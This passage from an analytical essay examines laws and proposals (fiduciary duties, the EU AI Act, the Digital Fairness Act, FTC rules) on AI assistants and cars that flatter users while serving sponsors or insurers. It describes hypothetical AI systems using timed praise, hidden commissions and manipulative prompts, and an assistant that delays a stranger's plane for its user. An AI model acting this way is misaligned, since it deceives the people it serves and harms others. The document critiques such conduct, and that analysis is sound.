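Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must put the interests of the people who have to trust them first. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold a lot of data about their users. Users depend on these companies and can't see what they do with the data, much as patients can't check a doctor's judgement. Balkin's duties are lighter than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising, but it couldn't invite people's trust and then use their data against them. General Motors' undisclosed sale of driving data would break that duty, while a disclosed commission on chargers might not.

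Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders. If a company makes its money from targeted advertising, its shareholders profit from the practices that users need protection from. A duty strict enough to protect users would end that business, while a weaker one would change little and make the company look more trustworthy than it was. They also worried that the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as reducing the power of dominant companies. Balkin's supporters can reply that companies have to obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what directors may do for shareholders, but this doesn't address the worry that lawmakers would settle for a weak duty.

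In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a stronger duty, which would bar companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Covering design matters for talking devices because timing a compliment for a weak moment is a design choice. The company whose car recommends C would break this duty even if it had collected the data properly.

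In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea directly to assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and puts users' interests first. They say designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the maker money, and tell users prominently about any they can't remove. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's objectives, and preferably users could also adjust the balance between price, speed, privacy and so on. In the charging example, the carmaker would have to give up the commission or at least disclose it when the recommendation is made.

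They attribute disloyalty to the business model, because revenue that depends on what an assistant recommends will conflict with the user's interests. They suggest tying revenue to whether people use the assistant, for instance by including it in the price of a phone or charging a subscription. They acknowledge that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them.

A subscription doesn't remove every conflict, though, because the company still wants customers to renew. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to a model that approved of them. Even a sleep coach with no sponsor could keep its subscribers by telling them they were doing well. The praise itself would then serve the company's goal rather than the user's.

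A device can also be too loyal to its user. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an assistant whose user has double-booked an evening, with his wife for their anniversary and with a visiting secretary-general. The assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's own consideration for others, with some hard limits. Cars need such limits more than most devices, even when λ is zero and the car ignores its sponsor, because a car that optimised only for getting its driver home quickly would endanger other road users.

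A lawmaker would still have to define a user's "best interests". Aguirre and colleagues suggest separating clear disloyalty, where a system gives worse advice because of a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are unclear. A court could then punish the kickback without deciding, for example, how much sleep a user should want.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) examines how people come to trust and rely on AI agents that appear supportive but pursue goals at odds with their users' own. The problem resembles Plutarch's, of the flatterer who passes for a friend, except that a company is behind the flatterer. Erickson groups the resulting harms into types, including covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance, and considers structural and technical remedies.

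Erickson's dilemma describes what praise adds to versions B and C of the late-trip message. The compliment makes the car sound supportive, so the driver is less wary when it makes a request that serves somebody else. Version A has no conflicting goal, so it isn't an instance of the dilemma even if the compliment is insincere. But Erickson's term describes a condition and doesn't specify who owes what to whom, so a court couldn't act on it without something like Richards and Hartzog's duty.

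### The case for third-party money

A carmaker could argue that its commission lets it sell the car for less. Health plans pay for some people's ElliQ robots, and insurers give discounts to drivers who share their data. If the law banned payments from third parties, some people would lose a device they like.

The charging example supports this defence up to a point. Moving from A to C costs the driver £5 and gains the carmaker £8. If the carmaker gave the driver £6 of that, both would be better off than under A. A device with a λ above 3/7 may then be part of a good bargain.

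But the carmaker doesn't have to pass on any of the gain, and the driver can't see whether it has. The discount may also go to the wrong people. Suppose half of drivers follow the recommendation, so the carmaker gains £4 per driver on average and takes £3 off everyone's price. Drivers who ignore the advice end up £3 better off, while those who follow it are £2 worse off even after the discount. A company could avoid this unfairness by selling the device with and without paid recommendations, at different prices, and letting customers choose.

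Companies can also argue that disclosure is enough, since adults can discount advice from someone on commission. Disclosure does have drawbacks for them. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) notes that overly prominent ads can interrupt a conversation and leave users less satisfied. Aguirre and colleagues reject disclosure as a general solution because they expect companies either to bury the notice in terms that nobody reads or, where the law forbids that, to repeat it so often that people dismiss it. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop trial, "Sponsored" labels hardly reduced a chatbot's persuasiveness.

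*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) also points out that even people who recognise a paid mention can't easily allow for it, because they don't know what the system would have recommended without the payment. A more useful notice would include that alternative, for example, "Without our partner's commission, this car would have suggested the charger beside the motorway, which is £5 cheaper." Few companies would want to provide such a notice, but any company that can calculate its gain from the recommendation probably could.

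### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Under guidelines the European Commission published that month, a practice falls under the ban only if it meets all of the article's conditions. The table assumes that the compliment is accurate, that a language model wrote the message, and that in versions B and C the driver doesn't know about the insurer or the sponsor.

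| Condition | Version A: driver's goal | Version B: insurer's goal | Version C: sponsor's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Met | Met | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Unlikely, since the driver asked for help | Arguable, since the car hides the insurer's interest | Arguable, since an advertisement passes for concern |
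| The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so changes what they decide | Not met | Possible, if informed drivers would have gone out | Possible, if informed drivers would not have stopped |
| The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Not met | Not met by a lost evening | Not met by the price of a coffee |

A company can meet the condition about technique without planning to manipulate anybody. The guidelines cover systems that pick up manipulative methods in training, for instance because those methods earned good ratings, as flattery can. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

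None of the three versions meets the ban's requirement of significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. For example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking may cause them some discomfort, but is unlikely to cause significant harm. By the same reasoning, a car that tricks its driver into staying safely at home is outside the ban, however much it undermines the driver's judgement.

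Repetition could change the result for version C, because the preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. A driver who bought an unwanted £4 coffee every week would spend £208 a year. That still seems too little to be significant for most people, though it might be for somebody in debt.

A device could easily cross the threshold if someone else set its goals. Suppose a delivery company's van tells an exhausted driver, "You're our most reliable driver, and there's just one more drop." If the software has learned that this sentence keeps tired people on the road, a serious crash becomes more likely. The Article covers harm to other people as well as to the driver.

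In the charging example, the Article's test depends on how much *U* the user loses, not on the size of λ. A device could give the sponsor nearly all the weight and remain lawful if the user lost only a little from each choice. Under a duty of loyalty, it would be in breach the first time it favoured the sponsor over the user.

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) argues that the ban was not designed to address people's relationships with chatbots. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". That requirement would not help a lonely 80-year-old who has grown attached to a robot.

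### European consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers before, during and after a transaction. Broadly, a practice is unlawful if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchase or other transactional decision that they would not otherwise have made. The directive does not require significant harm. Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can be a misleading omission.

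Version C therefore looks unlawful if the hidden payment is likely to affect whether drivers stop. Going into a café is a decision about a purchase, and the low price of coffee is not a defence. Version A is outside the Directive because the car hides nothing that matters to the driver.

Version B is harder to judge because staying at home isn't a purchase, so the law may not cover the message alone. But the same driver made other decisions, such as switching on the scoring feature or renewing the insurance, and a company that concealed the insurer's role at those points could have broken the law. A lawyer might also argue that deciding whether to make a late trip with a hidden £15 charge is itself a decision about what to pay for insurance.

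On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the substance of the old rules and add new ones for digital products. It is not yet law, and Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council will now discuss it. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

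Several of the proposed articles bear on devices that praise people:

- **Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten dark patterns on the proposed blacklist, including presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A car that praised "responsible" drivers for sharing their data would come close to that.
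- **Addictive features.** Article 17 would cover streaks and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains that it mostly requires an off switch. The Commission had considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models.
- **Agents with a conflict of interest.** Article 26 would apply to software that can make contracts for a consumer. If its provider receives money for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the software must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even from someone who has let it buy things unasked.

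Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the rule for agents as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". The rule would give companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because an assistant without them could act alone, while one earning commissions would have to keep stopping to ask the user. The German law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, says in Dolejš's account that the duty to inform users should keep agents from becoming "double agents".

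Article 26 would not cover any of the three late-trip messages as they stand, because the car makes no contract. It would cover version C if the car ordered and paid for the coffee. The article is less useful against insurers because it excludes financial services, so it would not cover a car that bought its driver an insurance policy on commission.

The ban on manipulative interfaces is broader, and version C would probably breach it. Whether version B would again depends on what counts as economic behaviour. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A driver who keeps the coaching switched on because the insurer's role is hidden could therefore have a claim, even without buying anything.

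The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current Directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, but the new text includes any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That might cover a driver who has been awake for 20 hours but not one who is a little tired or lonely, though Domínguez de Olazábal lists exhaustion and loneliness among the things that change how people respond to commercial pressure. DSA Observatory (2026) had argued for going further by making the exploitation of such digital vulnerability a breach of a trader's professional duties.

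Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, reports the technology industry's objection that much of the proposal duplicates current law. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that retailers asked lawmakers to concentrate on enforcement and real gaps. These industry groups have a point about version C, which the existing Directive already seems to forbid. But regulators have not been able to see the message, and more bans won't change that unless they can also inspect what devices tell individual users.

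### American rules on deception and unfairness

US law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's ban. The FTC enforces a general prohibition on deceptive and unfair practices, and Aguirre and colleagues suggested using it against assistants that seem to work for the user while serving somebody else.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. Nobody has to prove significant harm. Version C fits well, because a driver who mistakes the recommendation for friendly advice has misunderstood who is behind it and may buy something as a result. Version B fits if the carmaker let drivers believe that their scores were private, as General Motors allegedly did. Version A does not fit, because it misleads nobody about its purpose.

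The compliment itself could be deceptive in some cases. "You're one of our smoothest drivers" can be checked against the records, and it is false if every driver hears it. "You're wonderful" is closer to what lawyers call puffery, vague praise that reasonable people don't take literally. But even the false claim is deceptive only if it is material, which it might be if it helped to sell the coffee, but probably isn't if it merely put the driver in a good mood.

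A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This threshold differs from the AI Act's because a small loss to many people can count as substantial. The raised premiums in version B could meet it, since drivers can't avoid a charge they don't know about. The carmaker would answer that accurate pricing benefits careful drivers, and the FTC would have to weigh that against the secrecy. Version C is a weaker case for unfairness because the driver can see the price of the coffee on the board and walk out.

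Senator Mark Warner wants to add a duty closer to Balkin's. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes his June 2026 draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, which aims to make AI agents behave like fiduciaries and to create a federal registry of trusted ones. The bill is about agents that carry out tasks such as booking trips and shopping online, so it may do little about a car that praises its driver and recommends a café but doesn't make the purchase itself.
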